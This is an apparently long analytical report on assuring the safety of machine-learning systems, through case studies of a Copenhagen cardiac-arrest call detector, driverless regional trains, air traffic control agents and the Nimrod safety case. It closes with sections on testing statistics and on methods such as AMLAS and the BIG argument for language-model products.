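One problem was that the training calls probably did not cover enough languages, accents and voices. The team filed it under the principle of fairness, the requirement of diversity and non-discrimination, and the sub-requirement of avoiding unfair bias. It then added a short plain-language response asking for results broken down by age, gender, race and nationality. The 2021 paper lists ten such issues and some early recommendations, but leaves checking claims to a later paper.

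### What the team found

The Copenhagen service had put the detector into production in autumn 2020, after the randomised trial finished but before its disappointing results were published. The service also told the team that the detector lacked the CE mark that medical devices need in the EU. Zicari and colleagues thought it very likely that the detector counted as a medical device, and advised the service to ask the authorities.

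Callers did not know that software was monitoring their calls. An ethics committee had waived the need for approval for the trial, and only the dispatchers had given written consent. The team questioned whether the dispatchers' consent was enough, since the trial also affected patients.

The detector missed more cardiac arrests when the caller was away from the patient, for instance in another room or driving to the house, and when the caller didn't speak Danish or had a heavy dialect. Both findings would be useful in a hazard log. Ambulance crews had no structured way to tell dispatchers how a call had turned out, so dispatchers had little chance to learn when to trust an alert.

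The team could not rebuild the model because it is proprietary, but the trial's researchers gave the team an anonymised dataset. The team used the data to reproduce the trial's results, which checked the arithmetic.

Blomberg and colleagues write in the trial report that a dispatcher who heeded an alert was to send an ambulance and a physician at once, but Zicari and colleagues write that dispatchers were to ask again about consciousness and breathing. Both could be true if the questions came first. In that case the protocol explains less of the trial's failure than it seems to, because dispatchers already had an easy way to respond to a doubtful alert.

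### Agreeing on a label

Zicari and colleagues found problems easily, but they report that "the challenge was to stop responding", because so many specialists could have talked indefinitely. Two rules ended the discussion. Everyone had to write each problem on a short form and link it to the same European guidelines, and the working groups met separately so that one view could not sway everybody. One four-member subgroup held two or three calls and left the final wording to two volunteers. The team admits that this process loses some ethical nuance.

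A shared label can also hide a disagreement about what to do. One passage of the paper says that letting dispatchers ignore alerts will probably lead to more deaths, since the model catches more cardiac arrests than they do, while another says that people must stay in control. The merged list records this as a tension between autonomy and accuracy, which wouldn't help a manager decide whether alerts should be binding. The trial did at least show that obeying every alert would have required few extra ambulances.

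The team called eight of its nine tensions "true dilemmas", meaning any AI system for the same job would face them. One of the eight is that biased training data may make the detector discriminate against minorities. Yet the team recommends collecting more representative data, which suggests that this problem is specific to this detector and that its makers could reduce it.

The paper's discussion offers lack of trust as one hypothesis for why alerts didn't help, but its first recommendation treats the trial as having shown "an important lack of trust". The trial didn't measure trust. Hildt, who was on the team, later pointed out that nobody had studied the question.

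Merging separate groups' work can also leave contradictions uncaught. The paper reports that dispatchers helped to design the alert in several workshops, but the first issue on its list is a complaint that they weren't involved in designing the system. The complaint may be about the model rather than the alert. If so, the paper should make that clear, because the two versions lead to different lessons about involving staff.

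### The cost of excluding the vendor

To avoid a conflict of interest, the team excluded Corti and had no direct contact with it. The inspectors therefore knew the detector only from published papers and from what the ambulance service told them. One of Corti's engineers could have quickly corrected their suggestion that the software could explain an alert by pointing to words, tone of voice or breathing sounds. By the inspectors' own account, the model classifies a transcript, and its designers had made it ignore background noise because passing buses and scraping chairs sounded like a patient gasping.

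The ambulance service, however, was closely involved. The paper's abstract calls the team independent, but the text describes a "self-assessment" carried out jointly with the service, and the 40 authors include Blomberg and Christensen, who ran the trial. The inspection was therefore independent of the company that sold the detector, but not of the service that used it. The result was still unflattering to the service, which counts in the arrangement's favour.

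Zicari and colleagues conclude that independent experts should be able to assess a system before deployment. At least one later project, described in *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026), used Z-Inspection while developers were still designing a tool that predicts diabetes from genetic data. It also assessed human rights under standards that apply in Korea. *Lessons learned in performing a trustworthy AI and fundamental rights assessment* (van Vledder, Vetter and colleagues, 2026) reports a Dutch pilot with the province of Friesland and a government ministry. The pilot examined software that maps heathland from satellite images, where mistakes are much less urgent than on an emergency line.

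### A train manufacturer and its assessors

Driverless trains already run on many metro lines, where barriers keep people off the track. Regional trains run on open track, so driverless ones need software to watch the line ahead. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023), a paper by partners in safe.trAIn, describes the safety of such trains in complex situations as "still unsolved in general". The partners set out to build a safety argument for obstacle-detection software and fit it to the railway approval process for vehicles.

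DIN's *safe.trAIn* names Siemens as coordinator. The project ran from January 2022 to March 2025, six months longer than planned. RAILTARGET's *Siemens and partners launch safe.trAIn research project on AI-based methodologies* reports a budget of €23 million for Siemens and 16 partners, with a subsidy from the German government. That is roughly one and a half times the budget of York's whole programme.

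The partners listed by VDE, the German electrical engineering association, include software companies, research institutes, two universities, two standards bodies and three of the TÜV companies, which inspect and certify technical equipment. Developers can learn early from the TÜV companies what evidence an assessor will accept. The risk is that an assessor may later have to judge a method it helped to write. Including three competing companies makes the method less likely to reflect one assessor's habits, but all three have now invested in it.

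Part of the work started from known weaknesses of machine learning and turned each into something that people could check. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) applies this approach to the train, covering wrong labels, problems with synthetic data, and lack of robustness. For each weakness, engineers explain why it matters for the train, set goals, derive requirements that a tester can verify, and choose measurements or fixes that provide the evidence. For wrong labels, a requirement might be that two people who relabel a random sample of images disagree with no more than 1 per cent of the original labels (the figures are invented).

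This approach links the work of different disciplines. A machine-learning engineer can identify a weakness, a railway engineer can judge how much it matters at a level crossing, and a tester can measure it. Because the approach starts from a list of machine-learning problems, it won't cover hazards such as a control centre that fails to answer a stopped train, so someone still has to analyse the whole railway.

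A model that detects obstacles will need retraining as engineers find scenes it handles badly, so the partners also proposed a process that joins development, testing and safety assessment, and repeats all three when the model changes.

The safe.trAIn project aimed to produce a sound safety case for a driverless regional train. *VDE Schlussbericht safe.trAIn* (Heusinger, Serifsoy and colleagues, 2026) lists its main results as an analysis of standards, a safety architecture, a virtual test site and a concept for the safety case. The concept is not a finished safety case, which a research project could hardly complete for a train that isn't in service. Partners also wrote separate final reports, including *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (Röhrig, 2025) for TÜV Rheinland and *safe.trAIn* (Weiß, Drabek and colleagues) for the Fraunhofer institutes, whose task was to show that the AI methods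 were trustworthy. Separate reports make it clear who did what, but an outsider has to piece the safety argument together.

A set of published specifications known as DIN DKE SPECs has the best chance of lasting. VDE describes them as a reliable basis for companies and test centres to define the operational limits of AI on the railway. A DIN DKE SPEC doesn't need the broad consensus required for a full standard, so a consortium can finish one during a project. But it carries less authority than a standard, and railways don't have to follow it.

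### Air traffic control with the operator as a partner

Project Bluebird joins NATS, the main provider of air traffic control in Britain, with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) describes the project's main goal as providing a place to train and test software agents for tactical control, which means giving aircraft instructions that keep them safely apart. The partners have built a digital twin, a simulated copy of the airspace where aircraft fly between airports. The twin is probabilistic, so it can represent uncertainty, such as how quickly an aircraft will climb.

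*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes how researchers adapted the assessments from NATS's Basic course for new controllers so that software could take them. The course follows core requirements from the Civil Aviation Authority, the British regulator. The researchers think most academic work simplifies air traffic control so much that it loses core elements of the task. The course is also simpler than live control, but it keeps those elements.

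Using an existing exam also helps the disciplines communicate. Machine-learning researchers and controllers can both understand a failed exercise, even though the researchers may not know what safe control looks like and the controllers may not know what a reward function is. The researchers didn't have to invent a standard of competence, and they used one that controller trainers could recognise.

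But a pass would mean less for software than for a trainee. The exam is designed for people, so it doesn't test abilities they are assumed to have, such as noticing that a pilot sounds confused. Trainees also go on to further training and supervised work before they control aircraft alone. The Basic course can show that an agent lacks a fundamental skill, but passing it doesn't show that the agent is ready to control traffic.

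The results also depend on the simulator. If simulated aircraft behave more predictably than real ones, an agent will score too highly, so the project has its own framework for assuring the digital twin's accuracy. This framework covers part of the evidence that a safety case for an agent would need.

NATS has helped build the tests, so Bluebird has avoided the Welsh service's problem of knowing too little about the software. But NATS also trains the controllers whose work the agents would do, supplies the exam and might one day use the agents. The course is based on the regulator's requirements, which provide an outside reference, but the regulator is not one of the three partners.

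### The four arrangements compared

| | York programme | Z-Inspection in Copenhagen | safe.trAIn | Project Bluebird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | York overall; outside organisations lead many projects | Academics, most without project funding | Siemens | A partnership of NATS, the Turing Institute and Exeter |
| Who holds the data | The partners in each project; in Wales, the ambulance service | The ambulance service, which shared an anonymised extract | Apparently the industrial and research partners, who also used synthetic data | Apparently NATS, for real traffic and training material |
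| Who writes the safety argument | Project teams, often with York's methods | Nobody; the team wrote a list of issues and recommendations | The consortium, with assessors as partners | The researchers, so far for the simulator |
| How the disciplines meet | Joint projects and shared guidance | Workshops, written forms and a consensus meeting | Shared work on one safety argument and on specifications | A shared simulator and a controllers' exam |
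| What lasts | AMLAS, SACE and the Centre | The method, which others have since used | Specifications and final reports | Too early to tell; the simulator may have other uses |

Joint hazard workshops are rare in these accounts, though some York projects used STPA, for example on quarry machinery and on robots that share a workspace with people. Embedded staff are rarer still. The nearest example is from before the Copenhagen trial, when the lead researcher spent a month in the control room answering dispatchers' questions while they got used to the alerts.

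Of these arrangements, only Bluebird and York's project in Wales give the organisation that runs the service a leading role in shaping the evidence. VDE's list of partners in safe.trAIn includes no train operator or train drivers' organisation. That is reasonable for research on methods, but a railway that wanted to use the results would have to add details of its own hazards, staffing and procedures.

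### Who has studied the collaboration itself?

Participants have reasons to describe a project as a success. The University of York reports "numerous victories" from the Welsh study, although it didn't produce a working detector. OECD's *Assessing the trustworthiness of the use of machine learning* (2023) is an extract from the Copenhagen inspection team's own paper, including the benefits it lists, though it looks like an outside review. *Auditing of AI* (2024), a review article, highlights the structured way Z-Inspection helps experts agree, but it relies on the inspectors' description.

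More critical evidence comes from people who were partly involved in the work. Preston and colleagues criticise York's demonstrators from within York, and Rees and colleagues describe their own difficulties with data. Evidence from two groups further from the work shows that the disciplines are often separate. Delfos and colleagues interviewed Dutch professionals, and the National Academies committee found that safety engineers and machine-learning researchers rarely interact. Neither group compared ways of bringing the disciplines together, so their work doesn't show which way finds more hazards.

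The evidence on particular obstacles therefore comes mostly from single cases, though some are clear. Vocabulary is the easiest obstacle to demonstrate. Zicari and colleagues write that fewer than one in five alerts in Copenhagen were true, and call this "low sensitivity". They are describing a low positive predictive value, as the detector's sensitivity was 85 per cent. An engineer taking the phrase literally would lower the alert threshold to catch more cardiac arrests, and dispatchers would get even more false alerts. White found similar confusion over "hazard" in the NHS, and York's project teams used "human-centred" in different senses. Writing the number next to the word would prevent most of these mistakes.

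When a vendor assesses its own product, outsiders can't easily judge its claims. After trials in another German project, AutomatedTrain, Global Railway Review quoted a Siemens Mobility executive as saying the project had shown that fully automated driving on open railways was feasible. That may be true, but his company makes the trains. Excluding the vendor also has drawbacks, as the Copenhagen inspection shows. A compromise would be to require the vendor to answer factual questions in writing and correct errors, but give it no say in the conclusions.

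There is less evidence on how academic credit affects the way consortia organise their work. Only three of the Copenhagen paper's 40 authors report any funding, so for most of them the publication was probably the main reward. That may be why they published the long list of issues first and left the slow checking of claims for later. The Welsh team also published papers but no finished safety case. The references in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) suggest that Bluebird's researchers prepared several papers for a single aerospace conference that year. Universities reward papers, and a safety case is harder to publish because it is long, partly confidential and specific to one service. Academic credit could explain all three cases, but there are other possible explanations, such as the lack of access to data in Wales.

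Engineers in industry may treat safety work as a distraction, as one company warned Laher and colleagues. A project that needs a safety case has to name someone responsible for it and pay for their time.

The Copenhagen alerts made little difference, even though the project involved front-line staff early. Dispatchers discussed the alert's design in workshops, and the lead researcher introduced the system at four staff meetings with an hour of training each. A month of practice followed in which every alert appeared. Zicari and colleagues wonder whether dispatchers designed an alert that was too easy to ignore, but they have no evidence for this. A simpler reading is that the workshops dealt with how the alert should look, when the harder problem was that most alerts were false.

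Nobody consulted callers or patients. The service reasoned that patients in cardiac arrest are clinically dead and that callers don't care how an alert looks on a dispatcher's screen. But people who have made such a call could have said what they were able to see and answer, and whether they would want to know that software was listening.

Research on train drivers suggests that projects miss useful knowledge when they ask staff too narrow a question. *Beyond object identification* (2024) points out that software may correctly identify people on a platform but be unable to tell whether one of them is about to become an obstacle. A train takes so long to stop that the driver usually can't wait to find out. Yet many studies of drivers, like the AI research, had mainly tested the perception and identification of objects. Researchers who involve drivers only to label images would repeat that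 mistake.

Maintaining good relations with staff can also limit the evidence. The Copenhagen researchers chose not to compare individual dispatchers, partly because they feared losing the dispatchers' cooperation. Each dispatcher handles only 10 to 20 cardiac arrests a year, so the comparison would have been unreliable anyway. But the choice meant nobody looked for dispatchers who used the alerts well and could have taught the others.

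## How much can a safety case prove?

The Welsh partners never published a finished safety case for the cardiac-arrest detector, and even a finished one would have left room for doubt. The Royal Air Force's Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft had a completed, signed-off safety case when one of them, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board.

### What went wrong with the Nimrod safety case

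*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, examined why the Nimrod aircraft's safety case had missed a fire hazard of the kind it was supposed to identify. Fuel had leaked onto a pipe at about 400 degrees, in a part of the aircraft without automatic fire suppression. The danger originated in design decisions made from the 1960s onwards.

The Ministry of Defence had paid the manufacturer, BAE Systems, to write the Nimrod safety case. Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance* reports that the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, which reproduces the inquiry's summary, reports that BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified". Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod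 World*, said the fatal hazard was among those that nobody had properly dealt with. The ministry signed off the document during a PowerPoint session.

The people preparing the Nimrod safety case assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, according to the inquiry, quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. They gathered old design documents to demonstrate that it was safe instead of looking for gaps in its safety, a contrast drawn in Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. Haddon-Cave found the same habit in other military safety cases. He thinks Goal Structuring Notation can encourage it, because the claim that the system is safe is at the top of the diagram from the start, and an author can keep adding boxes underneath until the claim looks well supported.

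After two years without a known incident, an ambulance service's managers could easily make the same mistake and conclude that their cardiac arrest detector is safe. But a missed cardiac arrest rarely looks like a software failure, so the absence of known incidents is even weaker evidence for a detector than it was for an aircraft.

### Independent reviewers and reasons for doubt

Having someone independent check a safety case may not remedy its weaknesses. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, and the inquiry gave it a share of the blame, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. At the earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, a former railway inspector described a similar problem. He or she testified that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what happened in practice, and seldom asked whether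 the safety case itself was adequate.

A reviewer therefore needs enough knowledge to challenge the authors and enough access to check their claims. For a cardiac-arrest detector, that means rerunning the tests, listening to a sample of missed calls and talking to call-takers without their managers present.

Haddon-Cave's recommendations dealt with a different weakness. None of the crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's base, had helped to write the safety case, and very few knew it existed. He wanted the military to write its safety cases in-house, keep them short and give front-line staff a major role. These authors would know the aircraft much better, but they would also work for the organisation that wanted to keep flying it. He also proposed the name "risk case", so that authors would argue that they were managing the risks rather than assume safety. According to Feakins, Habli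 and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the ministry considered risk cases and rejected them.

A more direct way to counter the authors' bias is to have them argue against their own claims. Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases, uses "defeaters", which are reasons a claim could be false despite the evidence for it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists defeaters among the method's ways of handling uncertainty. Another way is to combine different arguments for the same claim, so that it depends on fewer assumptions.

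Suppose the claim is that the detector flags at least 80 per cent of cardiac arrests in a region. Possible defeaters include:

- the vendor trained the model on some of the test calls;
- the server dropped calls in the busiest hours, so the test covered only the quieter ones;
- the registry left out arrests that the ambulance crew judged too late to treat;
- the vendor has replaced the speech model since the test.

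The team writing a safety case can rule out a defeater with evidence, narrow the claim so that the defeater no longer applies, or record it as unresolved. For example, if the test missed the busiest hours, they can test the detector on calls from those hours or claim only that it works at other times. A team that wants its case to succeed may list only the doubts it can answer, so reviewers and call-takers should add doubts of their own.

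Greenblatt argues that safety cases for advanced AI are bad for developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that collecting evidence about risks throughout development is what a safety case is for. Their reply works for a safety case that developers begin early, but Greenblatt's objection seems right about one they write just before launch to justify a decision they have already made.

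In *Assuring AI safety*, Kaas argues that a claim that an AI system is safe can be knowledge, not only belief, if its support is appropriately structured. The flawed Nimrod safety case also had a structure, so much depends on what counts as appropriate. An argument that has survived serious attempts to refute it is more likely to qualify than one that nobody has challenged.

### How many cardiac arrests does a test need?

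Even with honest authors and good reviewers, the number of cases in a test limits what it can prove. Suppose a service wants to show that its detector misses fewer than 1 per cent of cardiac arrests. If the true miss rate were exactly 1 per cent, the chance of catching *n* arrests in a row would be 0.99 to the power *n*, which first falls below 5 per cent at 299 arrests. A run of 299 confirmed arrests without a miss would therefore show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the miss rate is below 1 per cent. At the Copenhagen rate of one arrest in 152 calls, the service would need about 45,500 calls, which would take more than four months at the rate the software processed them in the trial.

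The confidence figure means that a detector that misses 1 per cent of arrests or more would pass the test at most one time in twenty. The test also rejects many good detectors, since one with a true miss rate of 0.5 per cent has only a 22 per cent chance of catching 299 arrests in a row. If the service allows a single miss, it needs 473 arrests for the same confidence. The count starts again if the vendor replaces the model during the test. A service the size of Copenhagen's could never finish the test on live calls if its vendor did this every three months.

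The Copenhagen detector missed 15 per cent of arrests, so it would fail such a test almost immediately. It could still be useful, because the dispatchers missed 22.5 per cent. For a detector like this, the service needs to know how precisely it has measured the sensitivity:

| Confirmed arrests in the test | Arrests flagged | Measured sensitivity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,110 | 944 | 85% | 83% to 87% |
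| 100 | 85 | 85% | 77% to 91% |
| 20 | 17 | 85% | 64% to 95% |

The top row has the Copenhagen trial's figures, and the bottom row might be a service's first 20 cardiac arrests with Welsh-speaking callers. If the detector flagged 17 of those 20, it might be missing anywhere from one such arrest in twenty to more than one in three. Even if it caught all 20, its true miss rate could be as high as 14 per cent.

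### What this means for small groups of callers

A model can perform much worse for callers from a small group than for others without the test revealing it. A group that accounted for 2 per cent of cardiac arrests would have contributed about 22 of the 1,110 in the Copenhagen trial. To measure a sensitivity of 85 per cent to within five points either way, a service needs about 196 arrests. At the trial's pace, collecting that many from this group would take nearly 12 years, and the vendor would have replaced the model many times by then.

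Small samples can also make a detector look worse for some groups than it is. Suppose its true detection rate is 85 per cent in every group, and a service checks ten groups with 20 arrests each. There is about an even chance that the detector will catch 70 per cent or fewer of the arrests in at least one group. Managers who have seen a few such false alarms may ignore a real problem.

It would be circular for a service to argue that the detector probably works about as well for a small group as for everyone else. That assumption is especially weak for language groups, because the Copenhagen detector did worse when callers didn't speak Danish or had a heavy dialect.

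The best solution is to test on recordings. A service that has kept ten years of calls, and has permission to use them, can test a new model on all the arrests in a small group at once. Several services can also pool their results. This might work for English speakers with a particular accent, but not for calls in Welsh, because nearly all of those come from Wales. If neither is possible, the safety case should give the interval for the group as well as the average for everyone. The control room can then treat the detector as unproven for those callers and make sure call-takers ask them every question in the script.

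### Doubts that a larger sample can't remove

A confidence interval covers only the uncertainty that comes from chance. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, use a four-level scale from the economist Sheila Dow to show what else can be uncertain. The examples here are from an imaginary control room:

| Level | What is uncertain | Example | What would help |
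|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Events vary by chance | The detector catches 60 of 70 arrests in one month and 57 of 70 in the next | Looking at longer periods |
| 2 | The estimate may be off | It catches 17 of 20 arrests in Welsh calls | More cases |
| 3 | The evidence may be incomplete or beside the point | The test calls come from another city | Tests on local calls, chosen to cover the operating conditions |
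| 4 | People may not know which factors matter | Nobody has thought to ask whether the caller is in the same room as the patient | Narrower conditions, and close observation in use |

Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of arrests when the caller is beside the patient and 60 per cent when the caller is somewhere else. (These figures are invented, though the Copenhagen detector did have more trouble when the caller was somewhere else.) If callers are beside the patient in 90 per cent of the test calls, the detector will catch 87 per cent of arrests in the test. If they are beside the patient in only 70 per cent of live calls, it will catch 81 per cent in use. With 1,110 arrests in the test, the confidence interval would run from 85 to 89 per cent, which excludes the live figure. Testing ten times as many calls of the same mixture would narrow the interval but leave it centred near 87 per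 cent.

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, argues that a pass rate gives a good estimate of the failure rate only if the tests resemble the conditions the system will meet in use, and that nobody can fully describe those conditions for a complex setting. He therefore wants developers to find out which weaknesses in the model cause its errors, and how many of those errors other safeguards catch. In the example, somebody who had listened to the missed calls might have noticed where the callers were.

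The same reasoning applies to evidence from another service. Results from Denmark may not hold in Wales. The usual answer, and the right one, is to state the operating conditions and test locally. Narrower conditions make the evidence more relevant but leave fewer arrests to test on. A service that insists on local calls, in Welsh, from rural callers and with the current version of the software will have perhaps a dozen cases.

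Burton and Herd look for these doubts in three parts of a safety case: the description of the setting, the evidence, and the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. One of their examples is software that recognises pedestrians. Nobody can list every way a pedestrian might look, so the requirement to detect pedestrians is uncertain. They suggest requiring the software to detect every obstacle, human or not, which is easier to define. A control room could similarly replace "recognise a cardiac arrest" with "warn the call-taker if nobody has established that the patient is awake and breathing normally".

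They also propose repeating the assurance work in two loops. During development, engineers analyse the model's errors, revise the requirements and data, and retrain the model until the evidence is good enough. Once the system is in use, they update the safety case based on what it encounters. The service starts under tight restrictions, which are relaxed as evidence accumulates and tightened again if an assumption turns out to be false. The title of *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes a related idea, revising the stated confidence in an argument while the system runs.

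Some researchers try to calculate a single confidence figure for a whole safety case. Suppose the top claim depends on five smaller claims, and each has a 95 per cent chance of being true. If the doubts about them are unrelated, the chance that all five are true is 77 per cent. Depending on how the doubts overlap, it could be between 75 and 95 per cent. Burton and Herd point out that the figures these methods use for the individual claims are partly matters of judgement.

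Burton and Herd think a convincing safety argument may be possible if either the task and its surroundings or the model is well understood. If neither is, they consider it inconceivable with current methods. The cardiac-arrest detector is close to the second case, because callers' descriptions vary widely and the model is opaque. A service would have a better chance of defending a more modest claim, such as that the control room does no worse with the detector than without it. A randomised trial can test this directly, even if nobody understands the model, provided it also follows the patients affected by false alerts.

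Burton and Herd's paper is theoretical and does not apply the scale to a system in service. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, also start from the causes of uncertainty. They identify extensions to conventional safety methods that "may go some way" to closing the gaps for autonomous systems when combined in one framework. That wording seems about right, since better methods can show people where an argument is weak but can't supply missing cases.

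### Do safety cases make services safer?

The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and other industries have followed. Feakins and colleagues note that people who propose safety cases for advanced AI justify them by this record of use. The record doesn't show what effect safety cases had on safety, because the industries that introduced them also had inspectors, better equipment and new training, and nobody ran the same industry without safety cases for comparison.

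Accident inquiries provide the most detailed evidence. The Nimrod inquiry concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230. This was a careful judgement, but it concerned one accident, and the inquiry already knew where the fire had started. Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, also said that safety cases had become "positively dangerous" in the military because they gave people a false sense of security, although he still considers them invaluable when used properly. At the Ladbroke Grove inquiry, senior railway executives said their employees' contributions had been surprisingly valuable, which suggests that preparing a safety case may help more than the document does.

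Complaints about paperwork persist. Hazards Forum's *Risk regulation and innovation*, which draws on discussions in British industry, warns that demonstrating safety is starting to become disconnected from achieving it. It also reports that different inspectors reach different conclusions about the same installation. If this is common, whether a safety case passes depends partly on who reads it. These are participants' impressions, and the Forum doesn't say how often inspectors disagree.

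There is even less evidence for machine learning. Nobody seems to have compared similar services with and without safety cases for their machine-learning software. The closest to a measured effect comes from the AI Clinician project, where using part of AMLAS slightly reduced the model's hazardous recommendations, though only on its training data.

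## Can systems built on language models be assured the same way?

The Copenhagen detector has one task, which is to judge whether each call concerns a cardiac arrest. York's researchers designed AMLAS, their six-stage method for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe, for components with a defined task like this. Many newer products rely instead on a general-purpose language model, which a technology company trains on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model can hold a conversation, summarise a document or answer medical questions. A second company writes instructions for the model, connects it to a telephone line or a microphone, and sells the product to a hospital or dispatch centre.

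AMLAS still works for the parts of the safety argument that concern the service, but mostly fails for those that concern how the model was made.

### What changes when the model comes from another company

The developers of a general-purpose model don't build it for a particular service, so their safety tests may not be relevant to the service that uses it. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes "downstream" from "upstream" safety work. Traditional safety engineers work downstream, assessing a system in the setting where people will use it. Researchers who study the most advanced models mostly work upstream, on dangers that exist in any setting, such as a model that explains how to make bombs. Upstream tests don't show an ambulance service whether the model will understand a caller who says her father has gone a funny colour.

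The service also cannot examine the training data. Corti knew which calls it had used to train its detector, though the Welsh partners took a long time to agree on how to talk about them. A vendor that builds on somebody else's language model may know as little about the training text as its customers do.

Open-ended output also creates more kinds of error. A detector can miss a cardiac arrest or raise a false alert, whereas a language model can tell a caller that an ambulance is coming when nobody has sent one, or write a fluent summary that leaves out an allergy. It can also give different answers to the same input.

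Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that the company that owns a model may change it without notice, so a service can't assume it is still running the version it assessed. They list two other differences from older practice: developers discover a model's abilities only after training it, and testers often have no settled right answer to compare its output with. They draw the contrast a little too sharply, and concede that traditional safety cases already deal with probabilities, human operators and drift. The loss of control over updates seems the clearest difference, because the vendor may have no more say over them than the service does.

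### The AMLAS stages for a voice agent

Suppose a dispatch centre wants a voice agent, built on a bought-in language model, to answer its non-emergency line. Some callers will have an emergency, and the agent has to pass them to a person.

Scoping works as before, because the requirements it produces don't refer to machine learning. One requirement might be that the agent must not make a caller with an emergency wait more than 30 seconds to reach a person.

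At the safety-requirements stage, engineers can still set a target for the share of emergencies that the agent transfers, but they also have to limit what it says. A list of forbidden statements will always be incomplete, so it is safer to list the few things the agent may do, such as taking an address, texting a link or transferring the call, and have ordinary software block any other action. That software can stop the agent from cancelling an ambulance but can't reliably stop it from saying something false.

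At the data management stage, nobody outside the model company can judge whether the training text is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The same checks still work for the sample calls the vendor used to write and adjust the instructions, and for the test calls that an independent team keeps back.

Most of the model-learning stage doesn't carry over either. The vendor can log which language models it tried, how it changed the instructions and what happened each time. This is weaker evidence than a training log, because a new sentence in the instructions can improve how the system handles one kind of call and worsen how it handles another, for reasons the vendor can't trace.

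Verification is still possible, because testers can test a model without knowing how it was made, but it has to supply much more of the evidence. It also takes more work. If the agent should always transfer a particular caller but does so only 95 per cent of the time, one test will probably miss the problem, and 20 repeats have only a 64 per cent chance of revealing it. Old recordings are also less useful. Testers can play the caller's opening words to the agent, but a recorded caller can't answer the agent's next question. For the rest of the conversation, they need people acting as callers, or simulated callers that have been shown to be realistic.

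The deployment stage depends on the contract. Engineers log the assumptions behind the test results, and should start with the exact version of the language model. The service needs advance notice of any change to that version and enough time on the old one to rerun its tests. If the model company retires old versions on its own schedule, the vendor can't promise either, and the service must be ready to answer the line without the agent.

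### The BIG argument

Researchers at York have responded by building a larger argument around the model. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a safety case that is balanced, integrated and grounded.

"Balanced" means that safety is weighed in the case together with other ethical concerns, such as privacy, fairness and people's freedom to decide for themselves. "Grounded" means keeping the habits of established safety engineering, by starting from hazards in a particular setting and putting most effort into the greatest risks.

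"Integrated" means that a reader can trace a social or clinical concern down to a technical decision and back. The paper's example is the sudden jump in vasopressor dose that Jia studied in sepsis software. The original model would have changed the dose sharply in 35 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent for clinicians treating the same patients. The engineers gave the model information about how far the dose had moved and penalised large jumps in training, and the rate fell to 8 per cent, still nearly three times that of the clinicians. Measuring this rate let a reviewer check how far the change had addressed the doctors' concern.

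The argument has three layers. The top layer is an ethical argument that follows the PRAISE (principles-based ethics assurance) pattern. The middle layer uses SACE to argue about the whole system in its setting. The bottom layer covers the model and has two versions, one that uses AMLAS for models trained for a single purpose and a new one for general-purpose models.

PRAISE takes its four principles from medical ethics: do good, avoid unjustified harm, respect people's autonomy and be just. Transparency supports all four. The main claim is that the benefits, the remaining risks and any limits on people's choices are fairly shared among everyone affected. To support this claim, a service must show, among other things, that no group bears risk without benefiting and that the system doesn't entrench existing inequalities.

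For the voice agent, this raises the question of whether the people who benefit are also the people who bear the risk, which AMLAS would not raise. Much of the benefit goes to people who ring the emergency number, because staff are free to answer sooner, while much of the risk falls on people who ring the non-emergency line without realising how ill somebody is. The service may have a good reason to accept this trade-off, but under PRAISE it must state that reason. Habli and colleagues admit that few practical methods exist for turning such principles into requirements.

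The general-purpose layer is the least developed. For each dangerous ability, the model's developer argues either that the model can't cause an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk. The paper's examples of evidence include a joint British and American government evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The evaluation covered biological and cyber abilities and found that people could get round the model's safeguards. Habli and colleagues note that research on such arguments is at an early stage and has not yet faced independent scrutiny.

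Most of that evidence has little relevance to a telephone line. A dispatch centre would do better to treat the whole product (the language model with its instructions and blocks) as a single-purpose component, and to make the assurance case for it using the changed AMLAS stages. The BIG argument allows this because it lets authors link the two versions of the bottom layer.

The paper doesn't show whether the whole structure is practical. Its examples include a robot that helps people dress, a satellite that spots wildfires and the sepsis software, but each illustrates one part, and none takes a single system through all the layers. The team, which includes AMLAS and SACE's main authors, says case studies are urgently needed.

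### Two further proposals

In *What's Your Context*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) use the BIG argument to examine closed models, which a buyer can use but not inspect. Their examples include assistants that talk with patients and software that explains a self-driving car's decisions as it drives. They find that the way these models are developed can go beyond what methods tied to one setting were built to handle. They give engineers a set of open problems and considerations drawn from both upstream and downstream work. These can help a buyer decide what questions to ask, but they don't replace the failed AMLAS stages.

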